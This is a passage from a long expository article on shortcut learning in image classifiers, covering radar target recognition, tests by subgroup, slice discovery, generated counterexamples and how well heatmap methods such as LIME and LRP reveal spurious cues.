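ConvNeXt was trained on photographs before radar images. It seems reasonable to expect a network that started with radar to rely more on the vehicle. *SARATR-X* (2024) presents such a network as a foundation model, which is trained first on a large general collection and then further for particular tasks. The network learned from about 180,000 radar images by filling in hidden parts of them. According to the paper's conclusion, SARATR-X "opens the door to generalized SAR target recognition".

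Shaya repeated the experiments with it. On whole images it matched ConvNeXt, with 99.1% on MSTAR and 91.3% on ATRNet-STAR. With the vehicle blacked out it did better than ConvNeXt, scoring 79.2% against 73.3% on MSTAR and 67.5% against 63.3% on ATRNet-STAR. It did better on these images in every training run. Shaya suggests that practice at filling in missing patches teaches a network a lot about terrain texture, but has not tested this.

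These figures show that the radar model, SARATR-X, is better than ConvNeXt at extracting information from the background when it has nothing else. They do not support Shaya's conclusion that it "leans on" the background more. When the vehicle was visible too, the two models behaved similarly. On new scenes, hiding the surroundings raised SARATR-X's score by 9.3 points, from 16.8% to 26.1%, and ConvNeXt's by 8.0. With three runs of each model, this difference is too small to mean much.

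The model did not solve the scene-change problem in either set of results. It scored 6 points below ConvNeXt in Shaya's test but 3 points above it in the official results by Liu and colleagues, so which model scores higher depends on the training. Shaya also had to enlarge the images to fit the model and tried only one training recipe.

### When the vehicle itself looks different

Accuracy can also drop without a shortcut, because a vehicle's radar image changes with the radar's height. Shaya measured this effect by training networks on some of the four depression angles in ATRNet-STAR and testing them on the others. Each network trained on 230 images per vehicle type, regardless of the number of angles.

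Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. It was mostly above 75% at the training angles. Training on more angles did not help: with a gap of 15°, networks trained on one, two or three angles scored 57.9%, 57.5% and 56.3%. Adding a distant angle could lower accuracy because it left fewer training images from the nearby one. The result might be different with much more data at every angle. The table shows the networks trained on a single angle.

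| Trained at | Tested at 15° | Tested at 30° | Tested at 45° | Tested at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | – | 54.6% | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| 30° | 58.5% | – | 71.0% | 30.0% |
| 45° | 47.4% | 71.9% | – | 41.6% |
| 60° | 29.7% | 38.7% | 49.8% | – |

The steepest view was the hardest to reach. Shaya offers an untested explanation, which is that shadows, layover and the strongest reflecting points all change fastest at steep angles. Layover occurs because a radar sorts echoes by distance. The roof of a vehicle is closer to the radar than its base, so the image shows the roof shifted towards the radar, by the vehicle's height times the tangent of the depression angle. For a vehicle 2.5 metres high, the geometry works out as follows:

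| Depression angle | 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of shadow | 9.3 m | 4.3 m | 2.5 m | 1.4 m |
| Shift of the roof | 0.7 m | 1.4 m | 2.5 m | 4.3 m |

Layover changes fastest at steep angles, as Shaya says, but shadows change fastest at shallow angles. If shadows were the main problem, the step between 15° and 30° should have been the hardest.

A network that looked only at the vehicle would also do worse if the vehicle's appearance changed this much, so a shortcut isn't needed to explain the drop in performance. Shortcuts may add to the drop, because the ground also looks different from another angle, but the experiment can't show whether they do because it has no condition that hides the ground.

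Another experiment shows how missing data can turn the angle into a shortcut. Real recognisers compare an image with a library of known vehicles, which often lacks some vehicles at some angles. Shaya trained networks on images from two angles, with 30 vehicle types shown at both and 10 only at the first, then tested the networks at the second. When the angles were 45° apart, the networks recognised the 10 missing types only 9.0% of the time. The figure was 22.4% when no vehicle had training images at the test angle, so more complete data for the other vehicles had made these 10 harder to recognise.

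The networks labelled 89.5% of the images of missing vehicles as one of the 30 vehicles in the complete part of the library, against 75% for random guessing. In training, every image at the second angle had shown one of those 30, so the angle reliably indicated that the answer was among them. An average score would hide the problem, since the networks recognised those 30 types 68.6% of the time at that angle. A radar operator always knows the depression angle, so Shaya proposes passing an image to a human analyst whenever the library's nearest entry for a candidate vehicle is too far from that angle. Shaya describes the wrong answers as confident, but the experiment measured only which vehicle the networks named.

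### An Air Force test in 2021

A well-known military failure resembles the angle results more than the clutter results. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a talk by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer. Air Force Magazine summarised the report in December 2021. Simpson said the Air Force gave an experimental target recogniser slanted views of one surface-to-surface missile, then switched to a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. The recogniser was right about 25% of the time, but was "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

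The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so any of them could have caused the fall. Shaya's networks fell to 22.4% when only the depression angle changed, from 15° to 60°. That was a different task with 40 possible answers, so the similar figure is partly a coincidence, but it shows that a change of angle can be enough to cause such a fall. Simpson blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot quoted by Defense One, blames this kind of failure on too many images from one vantage point.

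Nobody in the Defense One report claims that the recogniser used the background, a mark left by the sensor or any other incidental cue. The report does not mention a test that changed only such a cue, or how many images the 25% was based on. An operator who trusted the program's own estimate of its accuracy, 90%, would have had no warning that the new sensor and angle differed from those in its training data.

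## Which tests can reveal a shortcut, and what do they miss?

Because three things had changed at once, the Air Force could not tell from its figures why its recogniser failed. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst faced a similar puzzle in Berlin in the 1900s. Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher, had taught his horse Hans to answer sums by tapping a hoof, and Hans usually tapped the right number. Hans often did so for other questioners too, so he passed a kind of external test.

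Pfungst found that Hans failed when the person asking the question did not know the answer, or when Hans could not see that person. He watched the questioners closely and noticed that they made tiny involuntary movements, such as a slight lift of the head when the taps reached the right number. He could then make Hans start and stop by making the movements on purpose. His book on the case appeared in English in 1911.

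Pfungst did all this without any access to the horse's mind. To begin, he only had to suspect the questioner, not head movements in particular. A questioner who doesn't know the answer cannot pass it on by sight, sound or smell, so one experiment covered every signal the questioner might give.

Tests of image classifiers also differ in how much the tester must already suspect:

| Test | What it requires | What the tester must suspect | What a bad result shows |
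|---|---|---|---|
| External test | Labelled pictures from another source | Only that the source may matter | The network does worse there |
| Accuracy by subgroup | A record of the cue for every test picture | Which cue to record | The network does worse on pictures with, or without, the cue |
| Controlled test | Pictures in which one cue has changed | Which cue, or which part of the picture | The network relies on it |
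| Generated counterexamples | A program that edits pictures until the answer changes, and a judge | No particular cue, but the judge must know the right label | The network's answer depends on something irrelevant |

### Pictures from another source

As in the tank story, an external test exposes a shortcut only if the new pictures break the link between the cue and the label. *Coloured MNIST* is a set of handwritten digits whose colour is correlated with the label. In two versions the colour usually agrees with the label, more often in one than in the other, and in a third the relationship is reversed. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that standard methods kept high accuracy on the first two versions and did badly on the reversed one. A tester who had only the version with the weaker link would have reported a successful external test.

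A random test can also miss rare conditions. Suppose a condition that makes the network fail, such as snow on a vehicle's roof, occurs in 1 picture in 1,000. The chance that a random test of 1,000 pictures contains no example is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. With 3,000 pictures it is still 5%. One snowy picture provides little evidence about accuracy in snow, and a tester who wants a 95% chance of getting at least ten needs about 15,700 pictures.

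### When ordinary scores do carry over

Ordinary held-out scores are more informative than these examples suggest. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) compared a wide range of models on shifted data that included variants of ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife photographs. Models that were more accurate on held-out pictures were also more accurate on the shifted ones, and the relationship was close to linear. Benjamin Recht and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2019 with newly collected test pictures.

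The line helps a developer choose between networks, but it is less useful for estimating how often the chosen network will be right, because every model can lose 20 percentage points of accuracy without changing the ranking.

Researchers often took the rising line between held-out and shifted accuracy as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare. A shortcut such as the grass behind a cow raises the held-out score and lowers the score elsewhere, so the line should slope downwards if networks differed mainly in how much they used such cues. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most shifted test sets don't change the cues that matter. They derive the conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on an incidental cue, and show that the rising line disappears when those conditions hold. They conclude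 that most of the leading test sets are unsuitable for revealing such reliance, because those sets still show the line.

That last step could be criticized as circular, because if a rising line disqualifies a test set, no test set could ever show that shortcuts are rare. The derivation isn't circular, but someone still has to establish, without looking at the line, whether the cues changed in a particular test set. The paper recommends looking for outside events that change the cues, such as a pandemic.

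Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, examined groups of pictures within the test sets instead. They trained hundreds or thousands of models for each task and recorded which shifted pictures each model got right. They then used a program to search for a large group of pictures on which the models with better held-out scores did worse. The table gives the largest such group, counting only those where the correlation between held-out score and accuracy on the group was −0.3 or lower.

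| Shifted test set | Pictures | Largest reversed group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Camera-trap pictures from another location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches, after training on other kinds of picture | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

Across all the X-rays, models' accuracy on held-out images and their accuracy on shifted data had a correlation of 0.86, but in the group where this relationship reversed, the correlation was −0.60. Models with higher overall accuracy did worse on patients with disease of the lining of the lungs or an enlarged central chest. In the camera-trap pictures, the reversed group included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, but not bobcats standing in the middle of the frame in daylight.

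A program that searches for a reversal might find one by luck, so the team used separate models to choose the pictures and to measure the result. Random groups of pictures kept the rising line, and the pictures that models most often got wrong showed hardly any relationship, so the reversal isn't just due to difficulty. It may still be small, because a correlation measures how consistently accuracy falls, not how far. Suppose network A is right on 70% of the reversed group and 60% of the other X-rays, while network B is right on 69% and 75%. B is one point worse on the reversed group, which makes up 77% of the set, but is more accurate overall, at 70.4% to A's 67.7%.

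It is unclear how often the line misleads. In one version of their abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues call it "often" an artefact of averaging, but in the conference version they claim only that it "can be" one. They also cite Teney and colleagues (2023), who found other patterns on some real datasets when they used a more varied selection of models. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the relationship.

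Labelling new pictures is expensive, so some methods try to predict a network's accuracy on them without labels. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that current methods do reasonably well on subgroups without a strong incidental cue but fail when the test data contains subgroups with one. They are therefore least reliable on the data a tester would use to look for shortcuts.

### Splitting the score by subgroup

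Suppose a test has 1,900 pictures of animals in their usual surroundings and 100 of animals in conflicting ones. A classifier that is right on 99% of the usual pictures and 30% of the conflicting ones gets 1,881 + 30 = 1,911 out of 2,000 right, or 95.6%. A reader who sees only that average can't tell that the classifier gets most of the conflicting pictures wrong, so researchers often report worst-group accuracy, which is the classifier's accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst.

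Calculating it requires a record of the surroundings in every picture. Delzer and Bender point out that such records rarely exist and are often infeasible to make by hand (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026). Many methods for correcting shortcuts still assume they are available.

The conflicting subgroup is also usually the smallest. With 100 pictures, the margin of error on the 30% is about 9 points either way. With only 10 pictures and 3 right answers, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Delzer and Bender deliberately kept their validation sets (the pictures developers use to choose between versions of a network) small and biased, as they would be in many medical projects. They concluded that having so few conflicting cases made that choice unreliable.

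A low score on a subgroup of pictures doesn't prove that the network uses a shortcut, because the network may have seen few such pictures in training, or many of their labels may be wrong. A tester can also split the pictures by the wrong attributes, such as age and sex in the hip-fracture study.

### Searching for a failure nobody suspected

Several programs look for failing subgroups on their own. The usual name for this is slice discovery, a slice being a set of pictures that share some characteristic. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, describe one that works in three steps:

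1. A model such as CLIP turns each picture into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists.
2. The program groups pictures that are similar and on which the classifier makes the same kind of mistake.
3. It compares each group with thousands of phrases, which CLIP can place on the same scale, and returns the closest as a description.

Domino needs only the classifier's answers, so a tester can use it on a product whose internals are secret.

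Eyuboglu and colleagues measured how often such searches succeed by building 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with a known subgroup on which the classifier fails. In some cases the subgroup was rare, in others it was often mislabeled, and in others an incidental cue was correlated with the label. Their method, Domino, found the subgroup in 36% of the cases, while earlier methods found it in at most 23%.

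In the last kind of case, which corresponds to a shortcut, a much simpler method did better than Domino on photographs. It sorted the pictures by their correct label and the classifier's answer. Domino's first choice of description was right in 41% of these cases, and the right description was among its first ten in 55%. The 2,000 animal pictures suggest why the simpler method can work. The conflicting pictures are 5% of the test but account for 70 of the classifier's 89 mistakes, or 79%. Anyone who looked through the mistakes would probably notice the surroundings. When a shortcut is strong and the test contains pictures that contradict it, finding the failing group is fairly easy.

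The experimenters had arranged these failures. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, instead studied the errors that a network already made when finding objects in everyday photographs. Fifteen computer science students looked at groups of pictures and described where they thought the network did badly. Johnson and colleagues then collected new pictures that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on them was at least 20 points lower than usual for that object.

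Of the 136 descriptions that could be checked, 51% were correct. The share was 73% for groups found by Domino, 49% for those found by another program, PlaneSpot, and 35% for random collections of the network's mistakes. Only Domino's advantage over the random collections was statistically significant.

Groups of pictures that clearly had something in common were no more likely to reveal a real weakness. Students' descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures shown were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on the two programs. Because the programs search for mistakes, they can collect the few snowy stop signs that a network missed and leave out the many it found, so the viewer wrongly concludes that snow is the problem. Students also disagreed about what they saw, and all three who looked at the same group gave equivalent descriptions only a quarter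 of the time.

*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) concludes that a search can suggest a weakness, but someone must check it on all the pictures that fit the description. In a medical or military collection, the tester may have few other pictures to check.

Newer searches do better, but in narrower settings. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, looks for exceptions in the training data. The method rests on the idea that a trained network labels typical pictures by a common rule but has fitted each exception individually, so a small disturbance changes its answer on exceptions far more often. On Waterbirds, using these exceptions to rebalance the training data raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true subgroups. *CB-SLICE* (2026) reports recovering known failing groups much more accurately than rival methods, by up to about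 65 points over one of them on Waterbirds. But it works only on concept-bottleneck models, which identify named features of a picture and derive the label from them.

Waterbirds, with its one simple cue, is a favourable case for these searches. Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *GH-ESD* that most benchmarks for them use similarly simplified cues and ask for a single label per picture. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like theirs could give developers "a false sense of security". A search also cannot find a failure that never happens in its data. If no animal in the test stands in front of a conflicting background, the shortcut causes no mistakes for the search to group.

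### Changing the cue

In a controlled test, the tester makes such pictures instead of having to find them. The experiments on photographs and radar images did this by hiding a region, swapping a background or making two cues conflict. They also showed that the alteration itself can confuse a network.

The tester doesn't always have to name the cue exactly. Blacking out the vehicle in a radar image tests for any cue in the rest of the picture, much as using a questioner who didn't know the answer removed every signal at once. However, this test doesn't identify which cue the classifier uses.

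Changing one cue at a time can also miss a real shortcut. Suppose a network reports COVID-19 whenever an X-ray has either a certain side token or a certain kind of border, and uses nothing else. On an X-ray with both, replacing either one alone changes nothing, because the other is still there. A careful tester would wrongly rule out both cues. Changing them together would expose the shortcut, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten suspected cues make 45 pairs, and 1,024 combinations if each can be present or absent.

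### Letting a program make the counterexamples

To generate a counterexample, a program edits a picture as little as possible until the classifier's answer changes, and a person looks at what it edited. This is the reverse of changing a cue and watching the answer. Delzer and Bender illustrate the method with a network trained to recognise smiling faces in pictures where a bolder watermark usually went with a smile. One edit turns the mouth up, which is a good reason to change the answer. Another leaves the face the same and makes the watermark bolder. Someone who compares the original with the edited picture can discover the watermark shortcut without having suspected it. DeGrave and colleagues used a similar method on chest X-rays.

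In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) also use the edited pictures to repair the network. When the judge decides that an edit has not changed the true class, they add the picture to the training data with its original label and retrain the network.

One of the five datasets, from an industrial laboratory, shows follicles, the structures that contain egg cells, in the ovaries of rats. The network had to tell resting follicles from growing ones, which biologists do by looking at the layers of cells around the egg. Growing follicles are usually larger, and a rule based only on size would be right for 1,235 of the 1,507 pictures, or 82%. The first edits changed the size of the follicle, which revealed that the network was relying on size. After retraining, the edits changed the cells. Average accuracy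 over the four combinations of type and size rose from 65.9% to 83.9%.

The method still worked in artificial datasets where the cue always agreed with the label. Such datasets contain no conflicting pictures, so testers cannot compute a score for that subgroup or find mistakes that would reveal the shortcut.

However, the evidence that it works when no one already suspects a particular shortcut is weaker than it looks. In most of the experiments, the judge was another network, trained on data from which the experimenters had removed the shortcut, so they already knew what the shortcut was. They tried a human judge only on the simplest dataset, which shows a square on a plain background. A human judge must also know what the label depends on. For example, someone who believed that growing follicles are by definition larger would have accepted the edits to their size.

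The result also depends heavily on the editing program. On slides of possible cancer tissue, the best program raised average subgroup accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7%, but none of three older ones improved it. So if a weak program produces no suspicious edits, that is little evidence that the classifier has no shortcut. Finding useful edits is difficult partly because tiny changes resembling random noise can also flip a network's answer without showing which cues it uses.

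Delzer and Bender compared this method with four others and found it the most consistently effective, though Bender worked on both studies. They warn that it takes a lot of computation when there are many classes, since each possible change of label needs its own edits. They also classify the edited pictures as explanations, so testing and explaining are not sharply separate. Like a test, the method involves changing the input and observing the output, but the editing program has to be guided by the network being examined.

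### A failure without a cause

Suppose a classifier scores 95% at its own hospital and 75% at another, a drop that may or may not come from a shortcut. The developers separately replace the side tokens, even out the borders and correct the inverted colours, and the network's answers hardly change. These tests rule out each of the three cues on its own, but they don't explain the drop, which may come from a fourth cue that nobody has thought of.

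Pfungst had an easier task than someone testing an image classifier. Once he suspected that the answers came from the questioner, he could remove all the cues at once by choosing a questioner who didn't know the answers. An image contains incidental cues along with the object, and a tester cannot remove all of them without first knowing what they are.

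## Do heatmaps reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected?

A developer who has run out of cues to suspect can try a heatmap, which marks the pixels that mattered most for an answer. The developer doesn't have to choose a cue and change it first. Dietterich's students learned about the bubbles this way. On radar images, however, two studies that used heatmaps came to opposite conclusions about clutter. How much a heatmap proves depends partly on how the program makes it.

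### Three ways to make a heatmap

The most direct way to make a heatmap is to calculate how the score for one class, such as "cow", would change if each pixel changed slightly. This rate of change is the gradient. Training uses the same arithmetic on the numbers inside the network. The heatmap shows the size of the gradient at every pixel, usually without showing whether the score would go up or down.

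A gradient can miss a pixel that matters. Suppose the score rises in step with a pixel's value until both reach 1, and then stays at 1. For a pixel with the value 2, the gradient is zero, even though setting the pixel to 0 would drop the score to 0. A variant called integrated gradients starts from a reference picture, usually all black, and gradually changes it into the real one. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by how much the pixel changed. In this example the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the pixel gets 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is the whole score.

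LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, needs only the classifier's output. It divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, makes many copies with random patches hidden, and records the classifier's score for each copy. It then fits a simple formula that adds a fixed amount for each visible patch, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. Suppose a picture has two patches, an animal and some snow. The classifier's score for "wolf" is 0.9 with both visible, 0.8 with only the snow, 0.2 with only the animal and 0.1 with neither. The fitted formula is 0.1, plus 0.7 for the snow, plus 0.1 for the animal, so the map marks the snow. The hidden patches may confuse the network, as the black areas did in the radar experiments.

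Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output score, dividing it among the units in the layer below in proportion to how much each contributed. Each unit then divides its share among the units below it in the same way, until the shares reach the pixels. Suppose the score is 10, and two units contributed 8 and 2. If the first unit got three-quarters of its input from the left half of the picture, it passes 6 to the left and 2 to the right. If the second got equal input from both halves, it passes 1 to each. The left half ends up with 7 and the right with 3, which still add up to 10. Contributions can be negative or nearly cancel out, and variants of LRP handle these cases differently, so they can produce different maps.

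### Wolves in the snow and horses with a copyright tag

To test LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier of wolves and huskies, using photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed some of its answers to graduate students who had studied machine learning, including a husky on snow that the classifier had called a wolf. Some students trusted the classifier at first. After they saw the heatmaps, which marked the snow, far fewer did, and nearly all the students named snow as a likely cue.

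This was an easy case because the students could see the mistakes, some had suspected the snow before they saw any heatmap, and snow is easy to see and name. The experiment is good evidence that a heatmap can draw attention to a visible cue, but the researchers had put the cue there and knew what the students should find.

Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) found a shortcut that nobody had planted. They examined an older type of classifier, not a neural network, that had learned to recognise horses from a standard collection of photographs. LRP heatmaps often highlighted a corner of the picture instead of the horse. Many of the horse pictures came from one photographer's archive and had its copyright tag in that corner. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised a horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, it classified the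 car as a horse.

Nobody can look through heatmaps for thousands of pictures, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also introduced a way of sorting them, called spectral relevance analysis. Delzer and Bender describe the steps:

1. Make a heatmap for every picture of interest, and shrink the maps to speed up the work.
2. Calculate how similar each map is to its nearest neighbours. One common formula is exp(−*d*²/2σ²), where *d* is the distance between two maps and σ sets the scale. Maps at distance σ have a similarity of 0.61, and maps at distance 3σ only 0.01.
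3. Use these similarities to place the maps as points in a space with few dimensions, where similar maps lie close together, and divide the points into groups.
4. Have a person look at each group and decide whether it reflects a sensible rule.

In Delzer and Bender's example with handwritten digits, half of the zeros were red and all the other digits were white. The heatmaps for the zeros fell into two groups, one for zeros that the network recognised by colour and one for those it recognised by shape. The heatmaps for the horse pictures also fell into groups, including groups for the tag, for horses with riders and for hurdles.

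Kauffmann and colleagues (2025) extended the search to unsupervised models, which learn from pictures without labels. Developers use such models to describe pictures for other programs or to detect faulty parts in a factory. Using versions of LRP adapted to these models, they found that one medical model rated chest X-rays as similar because both had writing on them. A fault detector relied on fine pixel-level detail and did worse after a change in the method used to resize the pictures. The researchers confirmed these suspicions by measuring how performance fell when the data changed, so here, too, the heatmaps were only part of the evidence.

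### Planted tags, stripes and blur

Published successes don't show how often a heatmap misses a shortcut or marks something harmless. To measure this, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted the shortcuts themselves. They used X-rays of children's hands (for estimating the stage of bone growth), X-rays of arthritic knees, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each set, they gave the images of one class a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background, cues that had nothing to do with the label.

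Planting a cue only gives a network the opportunity to learn a shortcut, so the researchers also had to check that each network used the cue. They took pictures that lacked the cue and that the network had not assigned to the cue's class, added the cue, and measured the share of answers that switched to that class, called the spurious score. For example, if the tag went with the label "pre-puberty", and adding it to 200 X-rays that the network had not labelled "pre-puberty" changed 180 answers to that label, the score would be 0.9. They treated a network as reliant on the cue if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class. The researchers used this controlled test to determine which heatmaps were right.

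The heatmaps came from four methods: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of 50 noisy copies of the picture, and guided backpropagation, which throws away negative signals on the way back through the network. The researchers compared maps with a standard measure of how alike two images look. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. They used it in three ways:

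- **Known cue.** They compared the map of a reliant network, for a picture with the cue, with an ideal map that marks only the cue. A high value is good.
- **Unknown cue.** They compared the maps of a reliant and a normal network for pictures without the cue. A high value is bad, because someone who has only such pictures would notice nothing odd.
- **False alarm.** They compared the maps of both networks for pictures with the cue, and also compared the normal network's map with the ideal one. High values are bad, because the map then points to a cue that the network ignores.

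When the researchers knew about the tag, the heatmaps highlighted it, but they also highlighted it for networks that did not use it. The table shows how closely the heatmaps matched an ideal map of the tag.

| Method | Hands, network relies on tag | Hands, network ignores tag | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
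| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better for networks that ignored it than for networks that relied on it. Anyone looking at such a map would have concluded that the network relied on the tag, whether or not it did.

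The blurred background was harder still to detect. Even when the researchers knew about it, the maps matched the ideal one only weakly, with scores of 0.13 to 0.35. This result is less certain than the one for the tag, because another table in the same paper gives 0.49 to 0.92 for blurred hand X-rays, apparently on the same measure. Still, a blur has no edges, so a map of important pixels probably wouldn't make it easy to recognise.

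The evidence on unknown cues is more ambiguous than the paper suggests. When networks that relied on a tag were given pictures without tags, three of the four methods produced maps that differed from those of normal networks, with similarities between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak by the researchers' own scale. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the maps would not alert anyone. They are probably right, because two normal networks that started from different random numbers would also produce somewhat different maps, though the paper gives no figure for that. A developer also usually has only one network, with no normal one to compare it with.

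Adebayo and colleagues tested two other kinds of explanation. The first, concept activation, measures how sensitive an answer is to a concept that the user supplies as a set of example pictures. It found the tag and the stripes when a user supplied them, but it missed the blur. It raised fewer false alarms than heatmaps. The second ranks training pictures by their influence on an answer. Users could spot the tag in the top-ranked pictures, but only if they started from a picture that had it. A program that proposes concepts by cutting pictures into segments might remove the need to guess which concepts to supply, but it picked out the tag as a segment in only 25% of the examples the researchers tried, and it did not work for stripes or blur.

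### Two hundred people and a defective dog classifier

The researchers also asked 200 people to judge networks that recognised dog breeds. About half had trained a model before. They rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") how likely they were to recommend a network for use. Some saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, some saw one of the other two kinds of explanation, and a control group saw only the network's answers. Half of the design was blinded, meaning that nobody told the participants about possible false cues. These are the median ratings:

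| Explanation | Normal network, not warned | Normal network, warned | Defective network, not warned | Defective network, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No group rejected the defective network without a warning. When warned, only the group that used concept activation rejected it, and those participants could see the tested concepts. Participants with heatmaps rated the defective network 3 whether or not they were warned.

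The heatmaps weren't entirely useless, however. Participants who had no warning gave the defective network a median rating of 3 with heatmaps and 4 without them, and the heatmaps did not lower their rating of the normal network. The doubt implied by a 3 might lead a careful developer to investigate. But sixteen medians on a five-point scale are coarse evidence. They are also noisy, since the control group, when warned, rated the defective network above the normal one. A quarter of the participants were unfamiliar with machine learning, so specialists might do better.

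The findings of the wolf study and Adebayo's study differ less than they seem to. Ribeiro's students had seen the classifier's mistakes and had to name a cue that filled much of each picture, whereas Adebayo's participants had to decide whether anything was wrong at all.

### A program that reads the heatmaps

A program might be able to tell the heatmaps of good and bad networks apart even if people can't. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) trained networks to recognise simple shapes in two collections of computer-generated pictures. For each of three cues (a small square, a stripe and random noise), they trained 100 networks with the cue planted as a shortcut and 100 without it. They then trained a second classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to tell from a single explanation whether the network had the shortcut, and tested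 it on explanations from the remaining 60 networks. The explainer divergence score is this second classifier's accuracy, and guessing would give 50%.

| Explanation | Collection of flat shapes | Collection of 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap (integrated gradients) | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training pictures | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

The heatmaps evidently contained a lot of information about the shortcut. On the 3D shapes, the classifier was right at least 98% of the time, even for pictures that lacked the cue and belonged to a class unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues say that a person would see no obvious sign of the shortcut in those maps.

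They also criticise the measures that Adebayo and colleagues used. In a made-up example, they scored a set of perfect heatmaps and a set of pure noise. The unknown-cue measure gave 0.991 and 0.996, while their own gave 82% and 51%. Adebayo and colleagues had reported a similarity near zero for two random images, so the measure seems to depend heavily on how the maps are built and scaled. The objection weakens the earlier study's numbers more than its main finding, because the ratings from the 200 participants do not depend on the measure.

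The experiment doesn't test shortcuts that are unknown in the relevant sense, although the paper's subtitle says that some explanations "may be effective" for unknown shortcuts. Training the second classifier requires dozens of networks with a particular shortcut and dozens without it, and nobody can make those without knowing the cue. A developer who knows the cue could add it to some pictures and see whether the network's answers change. The experiment would bear on unknown shortcuts if a classifier trained on the heatmaps of networks with one cue, such as the stripe, could recognise networks that rely on a different one, but the scores come from a separate classifier for each cue.

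The second classifier may also be taking a shortcut. It was tested on 60 held-out networks that came from the same two training procedures as the other 140. Anything that differs between the procedures, such as how grainy the maps are, would therefore help the classifier score well, whether or not it indicates reliance on a cue in other networks.

### Marking the watermark, used or not

In February 2026, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues returned to the copyright tag in *Feature salience*. They trained networks on three versions of a set of 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a pale watermark over part of the image. In the second, half of the pictures of each animal had the watermark, so it did not help predict the label. In the third, no picture had it. The table shows the AUROC for each combination of training and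 test pictures.

| Trained on | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark on half of each | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Watermark on half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the first row had learned to use the watermark. They had the best score on pictures like their training data, but it fell to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer associated with dogs. The networks in the second row were trained on pictures in which the watermark did not indicate a dog, and those in the third were trained on pictures without it.

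The researchers then put the watermark on every test picture and made heatmaps with five methods, including integrated gradients and two variants of LRP. For each map they divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels by the average importance of all pixels. A value of 1 means that the watermark got no special attention. The watermark covers about 12% of the picture, so at a value of 2 it receives about 24% of all the importance. These are the averages for cat pictures:

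| Trained on | Integrated gradients | LRP-ε | LRP-αβ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark mostly on dogs | 1.89 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| Watermark on half of each | 1.72 | 1.76 | 1.77 |
| No watermark | 2.44 | 2.32 | 3.18 |

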